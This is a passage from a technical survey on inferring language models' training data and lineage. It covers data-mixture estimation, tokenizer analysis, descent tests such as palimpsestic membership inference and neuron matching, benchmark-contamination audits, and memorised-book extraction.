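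Programming languages are even harder to estimate. StarCoder's data was 13% Java and 10% JavaScript, but the method put both at zero, and it put Python at 27% when the true share was 9%. The average error of 0.018 per language is less reassuring than Luo and colleagues suggest, because shares spread over 87 languages are nearly all small. Even an estimate with no overlap with the true mixture would have an average error of only 2/87, or 0.023.

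### The effect of the prompt

The wording of the prompt can affect the score more than the correction does. On OLMo-1B, neutral prompts scored 94%, while prompts asking for an explanatory style scored 23%. On Amber-13B, neutral prompts scored 79% and conversational ones 92%. Luo and colleagues recommend neutral prompts because they were the most reliable across models with known recipes, but an examiner without the recipe can't check whether they suit a particular model.

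Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that training a model to follow instructions can change what it writes about. The engineer wants a model that answers customers, so it has probably had this training. If it responds to every neutral prompt with a polite answer, the classifier will measure the style it learned in later training rather than the mixture of its original data.

The examiner must also list the domains in advance. If the model learned partly from court records and the list omits them, the method will assign their share to the domains that look most similar.

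### Estimating the mixture from a change in weights

WARP, published by Huang and colleagues in July 2026, estimates the fine-tuning mixture from weights instead of generated text, so it requires both the fine-tuned model and its base model. It assumes that training the base model on a text like those in the fine-tuning data should move its weights in roughly the same direction as fine-tuning did.

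The gradient of the loss on a text gives that push. It shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights the opposite way. WARP uses it as follows:

1. Blend the base and fine-tuned weights in 15 different proportions. The blends lie on a path between the two models and stand in for the missing copies saved during training.
2. Collect sample texts from every domain. At each point on the path, calculate the push from each text, and project it onto the direction of the fine-tuned weights.
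3. Rescale the scores at each point to run from 0 to 1, and average them by domain.
4. Convert the averages into proportions, using either a fixed formula or a small neural network that has learned from models with known mixtures.

Suppose a model has two weights and the path runs in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A text that would move the weights by (1, 2) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A text that would move them by (2, −1) scores 0.4, so it would move them little along the path.

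The fixed formula gives domain k, with average score m_k, the share

exp(m_k / τ) / (sum over all domains of exp(m / τ)).

The constant τ controls how unequal the shares are, and the scores don't determine it. With averages of 0.6 and 0.4, the larger share is 73% if τ is 0.2 and 88% if τ is 0.1. The neural network avoids this arbitrary choice by learning the conversion from examples.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT, an older language model used mostly for classification, and on the smallest GPT-2. They used four datasets, one each of sentence pairs, news, reviews and questions, and treated each dataset's classes as domains, so each star rating in the reviews was a domain. For each dataset, they drew 40 random mixtures and fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from each mixture. The table gives the average error per domain, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

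| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership scores added up by domain | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, best fixed-formula version | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, best neural-network version | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| Neural network with real saved copies | 0.074 | 0.121 |

Membership scores did better than the fixed formula on BERT, although Huang and colleagues write that the formula beats all the baselines. The neural network has the lowest average error for both models, but membership scores beat it in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The comparison with WARP favoured the membership baseline, because its threshold was the one that best separated true members from non-members. A real examiner wouldn't have that advantage.

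Surprisingly, the blended weights worked better than copies saved during the real training run. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training takes a noisier path, which makes the pattern harder for the network to learn.

The GPT-2 results are much weaker than the BERT ones. On the dataset with ten domains, the neural network's error was about 0.063, while assuming equal shares for all domains gave an error of 0.069. The corresponding overlap accuracies were 68% and 66%.

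The biggest practical obstacle is that WARP requires labelled samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, although not the same examples, and the engineer doesn't know that source. Huang and colleagues also trained the neural network on 32 models that they had fine-tuned on known mixtures from the same source. The computing time would be manageable. For a language model with seven billion weights and 2,500 samples of 1,000 tokens, calculating the gradients at all 15 points would take about an hour on the chip assumed earlier. Fine-tuning 32 more copies for one pass through 10,000 documents of that length each would take about ten hours.

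### Recognising a domain from unfamiliar datasets

An examiner without the right source might use other data of the same general kind, but *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, November 2026) suggests that this would make weight-based methods much less reliable. Rane fine-tuned one small language model on 18 datasets, each from one of five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. He used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that stores the changes as small additional matrices. A classifier then predicted the domain of a fine-tuned model after training only on models that used other datasets.

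The classifier was right 42% of the time using statistics of the weight changes, 61% using the values inside the running model, and 64% using the text the model wrote in response to 200 ordinary prompts. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. These figures are uncertain because there were only 18 datasets. The result for weight changes could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 19% to 64% after accounting for models that share a dataset.

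Recognising the exact dataset was much easier. When other models in the classifier's training data had used the same dataset, the classifier identified it from the weights every time, even when Rane drew a fresh sample of its examples. The weights therefore contained plenty of information about the dataset, but what the classifier learned from one medical dataset didn't carry over well to another. Rane used only simple statistics, such as the size of the weight changes in each layer, so a method like WARP that uses the direction of those changes might do better.

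Settings unrelated to the data also caused errors in the predictions from weight statistics. When Rane fine-tuned five models with larger LoRA matrices, the classifier assigned all five to medicine, although only one belonged there. The predictions from generated text didn't change with the size of the matrices. Generated text is therefore a safer basis than weight statistics for identifying the broad kind of data a fine-tuned model learned from.

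### Finding data that would produce a similar model

Gradients can also be used to search for actual texts. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts with a base model, a fine-tuned model and a large public collection of text. Its method, SELECT, has the fine-tuned model label the public texts, then chooses a set whose combined gradients would move the base model's weights towards those of the fine-tuned model. It adds one text at a time, taking into account those already in the set. To save computation, it uses only the final layer's gradient, compressed to 4,096 numbers per text.

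Choosing the texts one at a time avoids the many near-duplicates that result from taking those with the best individual scores. On AG News, the news-sorting task mentioned earlier, a model trained on the texts with the best individual scores reached 48% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen texts, 80% for texts chosen by SELECT and 88% for the original training data.

In this test, SELECT chose Wikipedia passages, while the original model had learned from news articles. None of these passages were in the training data, but they produced a fairly similar classifier. The method was less successful on two other tasks. For film reviews, it reached 64%, compared with 55% for random texts and 81% for the real data.

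A second experiment separates the two goals more clearly. Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion weights on ordinary documents, then looked for texts that could substitute for them. The table compares models trained on each set of texts. Distance measures how much the chosen texts differ in meaning from the real ones, so lower is better.

| Training texts | Perplexity of the resulting model | Distance from the real data |
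|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.31 | 1.331 |
| SELECT | 2.30 | 1.329 |
| Real data | 2.01 | Not reported |

SELECT closed more than three quarters of the perplexity gap between the random and real data, but its texts were hardly any closer to the real data than random ones. They were good substitutes for the real data, but the examiner could learn almost nothing from them about which documents the maker had used.

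Different sets of texts can change a model's weights in the same way. Suppose a model has only two weights. One pair of texts would change them by (2, 0) and (0, 2), while each text in another pair would change them by (1, 1). Either pair moves the weights by (2, 2) in a single training step, so someone who sees only the starting and final weights can't tell which pair the maker used. Exact ties are unlikely in a model with billions of weights, but SELECT compresses the gradients and only approximates the path of training, so a near tie is enough to cause errors.

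When Morris and colleagues mixed the real training data into the public collection, the texts SELECT chose became closer to that data as its share of the collection rose. But SELECT always returns its best set, whether or not the collection contains the real data, so the examiner would need separate evidence that a chosen text had been in the training set. The examiner could run the membership and dataset tests from the previous section on the chosen texts.

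Substitutes are enough if the engineer wants to build a similar classifier, but they are no evidence either way for a publisher who wants to know whether a maker used its articles.

### The order of a tokenizer's merges

Language models come with a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The tokenizer has its own training data, and the order in which it learned its tokens reflects what that data contained. Most makers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Many tokenizer files list the merges in order.

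Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, work backwards from this list. Each merge reveals that one pair was at least as common as every other pair at that stage. If α_i is the unknown share of category i and c_i(pair) is how often a pair occurs in a sample of that category, then

sum over i of α_i × c_i(merged pair) ≥ sum over i of α_i × c_i(any other pair).

For example, suppose the only categories are English and code. In equal-sized samples, "th" occurs 20,000 times in English and 4,000 times in code, while a double space occurs 2,000 times in English and 30,000 times in code. If the double space came before "th" in the list, and x is the share of code, then

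2,000(1 − x) + 30,000x ≥ 20,000(1 − x) + 4,000x,

so x is at least 41%. Another merge might show that x is at most 50%. Thousands of these inequalities can narrow the range to almost a single value. Because the examiner's samples differ slightly from the real data, some inequalities will conflict, so the method looks for the mixture that violates them least overall.

The examiner needs the tokenizer's merge list and sample text from every category, but doesn't need access to the model. The calculation takes between a few minutes and a day. The method also works for some closed models, because their makers publish the tokenizer so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

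In controlled tests, Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on random mixtures of text and estimated each category's share. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 points for a random guess. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because these domains share most of their vocabulary and are harder to separate. The method also became less accurate when the samples came from a different source than the training data. For mixtures of ten languages from the web, using Wikipedia samples raised the typical error from under 0.02 points to 1.7. That is still a useful estimate, and it makes the tokenizer method the most accurate one in this section for estimating the mix of languages.

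But the estimate concerns the tokenizer's training data, and a developer may train the model on different data. For LLaMA-1, Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's training data was 23% books and 11% English web text, while the model's recipe has 4.5% books and 82% web text. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. Without knowing the tokenizer's actual mixture, nobody can tell how much of the difference is an error in the method.

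Makers also reuse tokenizers. OLMo's tokenizer came from an earlier model, GPT-NeoX, whose makers had trained it on the Pile. The estimate for that tokenizer is 44% web text and 26% books, which is reasonable for the Pile but far from OLMo-1B's training mixture of 81% web text and 0.2% books. Using it as an estimate of OLMo-1B's mixture would give an overlap accuracy of about 60%.

A better check is a tokenizer whose training mixture is public. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used SmolLM's tokenizer, which was trained on 87.3% educational web pages, 11.1% synthetic textbooks and similar text, and 1.6% Python code. They report an average relative error of 9.1% for Hayase and colleagues' method and about 6% for their own. Their method estimates how often each token occurred from its position in the vocabulary,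 based on the pattern in tokenizers with known training data. However, they chose the known data to match SmolLM's three components, and someone examining an undocumented model would have to guess its components.

A maker could hinder these estimates by withholding the merge list, which *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues a model doesn't need to run. Zhang and colleagues' method would still work if the tokens' positions in the vocabulary followed the order of the merges, so the maker would also have to shuffle the positions.

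Tokenizers may also reveal individual datasets. A string becomes a token only if it occurs often enough in the tokenizer's training text, so an odd product code in the vocabulary suggests that the text contained it many times. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, turn this into a membership test. They compare the rare tokens that a candidate dataset uses with those in reference tokenizers, which take far less computing to train than reference language models.

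The engineer could use the language model's merge list to check quickly for Portuguese. If the estimated share of Portuguese were close to zero, the tokenizer would probably split Portuguese words into many small pieces, which would put the model at a disadvantage whatever its training data contained. But fine-tuning usually leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so the merge list can't show what data the maker added to a base model later.

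## Tests of whether one model descends from another

The maker of the engineer's language model probably fine-tuned it from a public base model. If so, its training data includes everything the base was trained on, and identifying a well-documented base would answer much of the engineer's question. If the base were OLMo, for example, the engineer could look up the original training text, but not the data the maker added in fine-tuning. Identifying a base whose data is secret would help much less.

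A matching tokenizer is only weak evidence of descent, since unrelated models can share one, as OLMo and GPT-NeoX do. Stronger tests use the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples or the starting weights. Two separate training runs would almost never share these by chance, even if they used the same documents.

### The palimpsest test

Texts seen late in a language model's training leave stronger traces than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, call this palimpsestic, after manuscripts on which older writing is still faintly visible beneath newer writing. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, gives an example from OLMo-2 7B. The model's loss on a text that appeared once in training fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55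 as training continued on other text.

The test looks for these fading traces in a suspect model:

1. Take a random sample of the base model's training texts, and note when each appeared in training.
2. Measure the log-likelihood of each text under the suspect model.
3. Subtract its log-likelihood under a model unrelated to the base, to allow for some texts being easier to predict.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these differences and the training order.

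Suppose the sample has five texts.

| Position in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in log-likelihood | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Rank of the difference | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The ranks match the training order except that one neighbouring pair is swapped, which gives a correlation of 0.9. If the suspect is independent of the base's training run, all 120 possible orders of the five texts are equally likely. Only the perfect match and the four orders that swap one neighbouring pair give a correlation of at least 0.9, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04.

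The guarantee holds whatever data either model trained on, provided the base model's developer shuffled the training data at random. Familiar text can cause errors in an ordinary membership test, but shuffling makes it as likely to come early in the training order as late. The false positive rate is therefore known in advance, as it is for the random codes described earlier.

In real models the correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of 0.16 with 10,000 texts and about 10⁻²³ with a million.

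### Results on Pythia and OLMo

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived from Pythia or OLMo, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for 34 of them, taking the best result where they tried several training orders. (The abstract mentions six exceptions, but the tables show seven.) Three of the exceptions were OLMo models with p-values still below 10⁻⁴. The other four were Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights, and the test gave no strong evidence of ancestry for three of these. Fine-tuning had raised those three models' loss on text like the original training data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so they had lost much of what the base model had learned.

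Six models unrelated to the Pythia training orders all had p-values above 0.1. Pythia-2.8b-deduped was supposedly trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its likelihoods matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰), so it was probably mislabelled.

Most of the Pythia tests used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, and the OLMo tests used 1 million or 5 million. Running a model with 6.9 billion weights on a million sequences took about 75 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that testing a hosted model would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini. If the service returns only text, the examiner can give it the start of each training sequence and check whether it produces the correct next token. With 3 million sequences from OLMo, one attempt at each gave a p-value of 0.00016.

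The choice of unrelated model affects how much the test can detect, but not its false positive rate. In one 20-million-token test of a Pythia model, the p-value was 0.21 without an unrelated model, 0.008 with Llama 3 as the unrelated model, and 10⁻¹⁹ with another Pythia model that had trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

Anyone outside the company that made the base model, including the engineer, needs the training order to run the test. That order is available for Pythia and OLMo. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to release the full order could disclose it for only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia pages.

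### Testing text alone

Sometimes an examiner has only text that a suspect model may have written, such as posts from a social media account. A language model sometimes repeats phrases from its training data, and is more likely to repeat those it saw recently in training. The examiner can count the phrases that the suspect text shares with each batch of training data, and correlate the counts with the order of the batches.

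This version still gives a valid p-value, but it needs far more text from the suspect model. On an unmodified Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After the model had trained for another 43,000 steps, the median was still 0.29 with 19.2 million tokens.

Another version needs much less text but far more computation. The examiner retrains copies of the base through the last part of its training, with the data in new random orders, and checks whether the suspect text is unusually likely under the original compared with the copies. Kuditipudi and colleagues could test this with little computation on OLMo-2 7B because its makers had already released copies trained on different orders of the same 50 billion tokens. With 640 tokens of text, the approximate p-values had a median of 0.0014, but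 a quarter were 0.06 or more. Retraining just one copy on those 50 billion tokens would take about two months on the chip assumed earlier.

### Matching neurons in two sets of weights

An examiner who has both models' weights can use the order of the neurons instead of the order of the texts. Standard random starting weights make every order of a layer's neurons equally likely, and fine-tuning leaves each neuron in its place. The first neuron in a fine-tuned model should therefore still resemble the first neuron in its base, while the first neuron in a separately trained model is no more likely to resemble that one than any other in the layer.

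*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, then measures the rank correlation between their positions. In a layer of five neurons, the positions in two independent models would all match only once in 120 times. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so a perfect match by chance is much less likely. The test combines the p-values from all the layers.

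The p-value is exact if one of the models had random starting weights and its training procedure treated all neuron positions alike. The other model can have been trained in any way, so a company that knows how it trained its own base model can test a suspected descendant without having to trust that model's developer.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share Llama-7B's architecture. The test gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and Llemma, which was trained on a further 750 billion tokens. It also linked a leaked model, Miqu-70B, to Llama 2-70B.

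Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling its neurons after fine-tuning, which leaves the outputs unchanged. A more robust test uses the fact that in many language models, each neuron multiplies two values that it calculates with separate weights. Shuffling the neurons should preserve the outputs only if both sets of weights move in the same way. The test pairs the two models' neurons twice, once by each value, and checks whether the pairings agree. If neuron 1 has moved to position 4, both pairings should link 1 with 4.

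Zhu and colleagues have not proved what the robust test's false positive rate is. Across the 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. They also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different starting weights. Testing the two against each other at four stages of training gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The decline could be chance, but training stopped at 18 billion tokens, so the experiment can't rule out false positives between similar models that have trained for much longer.

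Zhu and colleagues replaced individual blocks of neurons in Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with new random ones and trained these to imitate the old blocks. The robust test still detected the relation to Llama 2 in every replaced block. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when it pruned the model to make Llama 3.2-3B.

Testing a method on lightly fine-tuned models, which are an easier case, can make it look more reliable than it is. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that most earlier evaluations used such models. Their own method uses a model's preferences for particular tokens, which come from its random starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes these preferences as detectable at any later point in training.

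### Similarity of weight spectra

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, compare models by alpha, the tail exponent of a layer's weight spectrum. They calculate alpha for seven weight matrices in every layer and measure how similarly it rises and falls from layer to layer in two models. The calculation took under six minutes for Llama-2-7B and needs no text.

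In one test, each of 128 fine-tuned models was matched to the most similar of eight base models, and 126 of the matches were correct. But the true base was always one of the eight options. If it might be missing, the examiner also needs to know how high a similarity score must be to indicate descent.

No threshold would have separated related from unrelated models in their comparisons with Llama-2-7B. The original Llama-7B, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.92, higher than every pruned or merged model in the experiment. Zhu and colleagues' tests of neuron positions gave p-values of 0.60 and 0.25 for the same two Llama models, correctly indicating no relation.

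Shuffling neurons doesn't change a spectrum, but rescaling them separately can change alpha, as in the earlier ReLU calculation. This is also true in the kind of layer that Zhu and colleagues study. Zhang and colleagues tested only rescaling of whole matrices, which doesn't change alpha. Neuron matching should still work after both kinds of rescaling, because it compares the patterns of the neurons' values and ignores their size.

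The table compares the tests. For spectral signatures it gives the similarity scores.

| Test | Further training | Pruning | Merging | Shuffled neurons | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palimpsest test | Worked after 2.3 trillion more tokens | Not reported | Worked on averaged models | No effect | p-value with a guaranteed false positive rate |
| Neuron positions | Worked after 750 billion more tokens | Needs layers of equal size | Found parts copied from another model | Misses the relation | p-value with a guaranteed false positive rate |
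| Agreement of two neuron pairings | Worked, even on retrained blocks | Identified the layers kept | Not reported | No effect | Behaves like a p-value, but without proof |
| Spectral signature | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.89 with 30% or 50% of weights removed, 0.40 with 70% | 0.80 to 0.87 | No effect | Similarity score |

### Recovering the parents of a merged model

People often merge several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) shows that an examiner can recover the proportions if the parent models are known. Suppose fine-tuning changed two of the base model's weights by (2, 0) in one parent and (0, 1) in the other. If the merged model differs from the base by (1.2, 0.4), it is 60% the first parent and 40% the second.

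The method was tested on merged models whose makers had published the recipe, and for one of these, every estimated proportion was within 0.011 of the published value. Adding an irrelevant second parent improves the fit a little by chance, so the program reports a merge only when the extra parents reduce the remaining error by at least 30%.

### Similar outputs without shared weights

Two models can behave alike because they learned from the same text, even if neither descends from the other. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 models 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and measured the overlap between each pair's 20 most likely next tokens. Models with no documented relation averaged 0.22. Fine-tuned models and their bases averaged 0.39, but separately trained models with identical training data averaged 0.48. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the last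 two averages were almost equal, at 0.33 and 0.35.

A high overlap is therefore a clue that two models share training data, even if they don't share weights, but it can't establish that one descends from the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the same problem with an earlier test based on matching outputs. That test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for two Pythia models from separate training runs. The two models' outputs were more alike than the outputs of one of them and its fine-tuned descendant.

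Output comparisons are still useful for choosing which candidates to examine. Wu and colleagues used them to search 33 candidates for the bases of five models. The true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four, usually behind a close relative. *FNF* (2026) compares activity inside the models instead, and reports a match when the models had different depths and when their neurons had been shuffled and rescaled.

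### Descent and distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, but the student doesn't have to descend from the teacher. For example, DeepSeek made the five models in Wu and colleagues' search by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text generated by its larger model, R1. R1 was therefore their teacher, although they inherited their weights from Qwen or Llama.

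A weight test should link these models to Qwen or Llama but not to R1. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if their starting weights were independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that comparing weights cannot detect distillation. The result of the palimpsest test is less certain. The text-only version shows that a teacher's text can carry traces of the teacher's training order, so a student that learned from enough of that text might also have a low p-value.

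The difference matters for provenance because a student trains on its teacher's answers and may never train on the teacher's original documents. It could still learn the contents of the returns guide if the teacher repeated them. Finding the teacher requires different methods. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) can choose among several candidate teachers by examining the student's weights, without access to the teachers' weights. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) assumes that the examiner can query both models.

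### Looking for the engineer's base model

The engineer could start with Bin Adil and Aamir's program, which compares a model with 37 public bases. For a model with seven billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes and takes about two minutes on a laptop. In a test on 15 models, it found the correct parent for all 13 whose parent was among the candidates, and raised no false alarms in 107 other comparisons. This doesn't rule out a false positive rate of 1%, since even if those comparisons were independent, a program with that rate would have about a one in three chance of raising no false alarms. The engineer could then confirm a match with one of Zhu and colleagues' tests.

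If the program finds no match, the model might still descend from a base outside the 37, or from one of them after heavy changes. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that long further training and removing whole parts of a model can greatly alter the features that weight comparisons use.

A match also doesn't show which model came first. If the engineer's model and Vicuna both descend from Llama 2, all three pairs of models will have tiny p-values, whether the maker started from Llama 2 or from Vicuna. Either way, the model's training data includes Llama 2's, but if the maker started from Vicuna, it also includes Vicuna's fine-tuning data.

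## Audits of released models whose training data is secret

The engineer might find a base model whose own training data is secret, such as Qwen 2.5. The engineer would then have to test that model directly, with no published recipe to check the result against. To learn how far to trust such tests, researchers have tried the main methods on released models whose training data they knew well enough to check the methods' answers.

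### 335 tests on 25 open models

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three methods to 25 open models with up to 27 billion weights. Each test asked whether a model's maker had trained it on a particular set of examples, usually the training or test questions of a benchmark. Two of the methods were Maini and colleagues' dataset inference and Zhao and colleagues' version with synthetic held-out text. The third was CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It works as follows:

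1. Measure the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of one example.
2. Put another example from the same dataset in front of it, and measure again.
3. Repeat for every example. The score is the share of examples for which the log-probability fell.

Zawalski and colleagues test whether a model trained on a dataset by adding another example from that dataset to the prompt. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra example usually raises the log-probability of the example being tested, because it shows the format and vocabulary. A model that trained on the dataset already knows these, and the extra text can disrupt what it has memorised. The score is the percentage of tested examples whose log-probability falls, so 170 out of 200 gives 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning that the model may have trained on the dataset. The method needs token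 probabilities and two forward passes per example, one with the extra text and one without.

On models with known training data, CoDeC separated used from unused datasets with an AUC of 99.9%. But the unused datasets were newer than the models and often a different kind of text, such as school arithmetic problems instead of scientific papers. Fine-tuning a model on some questions from the MMLU benchmark also gave it a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it hadn't been trained on. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a kind of text, and Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on a dataset doesn't prove the model's maker trained on it.

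Zarzecki and colleagues' tests gave the right answer 201 times out of 335 (60%). The table shows the number of right answers out of the number of tests.

| Models and data | Dataset inference | Synthetic held-out text | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, exam questions | 18 of 28 | Not tested | 11 of 28 |
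| PLLuM (Polish models), fine-tuning data | 47 of 66 | Not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

In most of these tests, the maker had not used the data. The published results imply that always answering "not used" would have been correct about 65% of the time, though it would have missed all contamination. Only dataset inference was more accurate. CoDeC's total is low partly because scores between 60% and 80% count as inconclusive, and so not as correct.

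### How each method failed

Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference on OLMo 2, using each benchmark's test questions as the held-out set for its training questions. The maker of OLMo 2 had trained it on the training questions of GSM8K, but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. Dataset inference gave positive results for all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. The false positives for MMLU and DROP probably arose because their training and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

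The method also missed real training data. All seven medical models had trained on questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, but the method detected this in none of them. It detected training on MedMCQA, another set of medical questions, in four of the seven. For PLLuM, it missed the ordinary fine-tuning data but flagged the alignment data (examples of preferred answers) for all 11 versions, including base versions that had not trained on it.

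The version with synthetic text failed because its generator had too little text to learn from. With only 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, the generator wrote endings that a classifier could easily tell from real ones, with an AUC of 0.88 on web pages. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly all the text, the AUC fell to 0.55 and the number of correct answers on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Few benchmarks have that much text. On OLMo 2, the method gave 13 correct answers out of 15, but 12 of those were negatives, and it found only one of the three real cases.

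CoDeC gave every part of the Pile a score above 80%, whether or not Pythia had trained on it. On OLMo 2, its scores fell as the models got larger, and the questions used in training didn't score higher than the others. CoDeC was more useful for broad comparisons. On average, OLMo 2's pretraining text scored highest, followed by its fine-tuning data and then benchmarks it had never trained on.

A benchmark's author could remove the main weakness of dataset inference by choosing some questions at random and never publishing them. The unpublished questions would then differ from the published ones only by chance, though the author would need hundreds of unpublished questions.

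### What the audit found about industry models

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The 335 results exclude these tests because nobody outside the companies can check the answers. Dataset inference often indicated that the models had trained on benchmark questions, and most of the families had elevated CoDeC scores. Gemma 3 had consistently lower CoDeC scores and was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Google probably didn't train it on GSM8K's training questions.

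A comparison between model families is better evidence than a single result, because any difference in style between the training and test questions is the same for every model. But a negative result is weak evidence, because the method missed MedQA all seven times. The positive results on MMLU and DROP are no stronger, since the method wrongly flagged both for OLMo 2. The audit therefore gives reason to suspect some models more than others, but it doesn't establish what any of them trained on.

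### Long passages from books

Verbatim extraction gives much stronger evidence. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Every ten characters through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

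To reach this threshold, a model must give the correct token an average probability of about 87% over 50 consecutive tokens, which is an average loss of 0.14 per token. The warranty page in the earlier example had a loss of 1.2, which is low for ordinary text, but 50 tokens at that loss have a joint probability of about 10⁻²⁶. A long passage of original prose almost never reaches the threshold unless the model has memorised it.

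Cooper and colleagues checked this on books published after the models' training. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations was at least a trillion times less probable than the threshold. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. They extracted only widely copied passages from it, such as Bible verses and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

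Llama 3.1 70B, which is known to have been trained on Books3, memorised almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

Cooper and colleagues extracted distinctive text from the three models whose training data was secret (DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) and concluded that each had trained on at least parts of some of the books. The extracted passages covered 3.9% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* for DeepSeek and 5.8% for Qwen, compared with 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. These results don't show that the makers used Books3, because the same passages may have appeared elsewhere online.

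Hosted models can reproduce much longer passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the longest nearly exact passage of *Harry Potter* extracted from each of four models: 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1.

Failure to extract a book from a model is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* is in Books3, so Llama 3.1 70B was trained on it, but researchers could extract less than 0.4% of the book at a threshold of 1%. The result also depends on the length of the prompt. Prompts of 50 tokens recovered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model, and prompts of 800 tokens recovered nearly 80%. A company can also train or filter a hosted model so that it no longer repeats text it has memorised.

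### Guessing improbable words

Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, looked for memorised text that a model won't recite. Their method needs only text output:

1. Use a small model, BERT, to find words in a passage that are hard to predict from the rest.
2. Hide one of these words at a time, and ask the target model to fill it in.
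3. Count the passage as memorised if the model recovers at least two of them.

One of the researchers' passages reads "both Jack and I sat perfectly still with our radar humming". Few people who hadn't read the book would guess "radar" if it were hidden. The researchers can also hide characters' names in passages of fiction.

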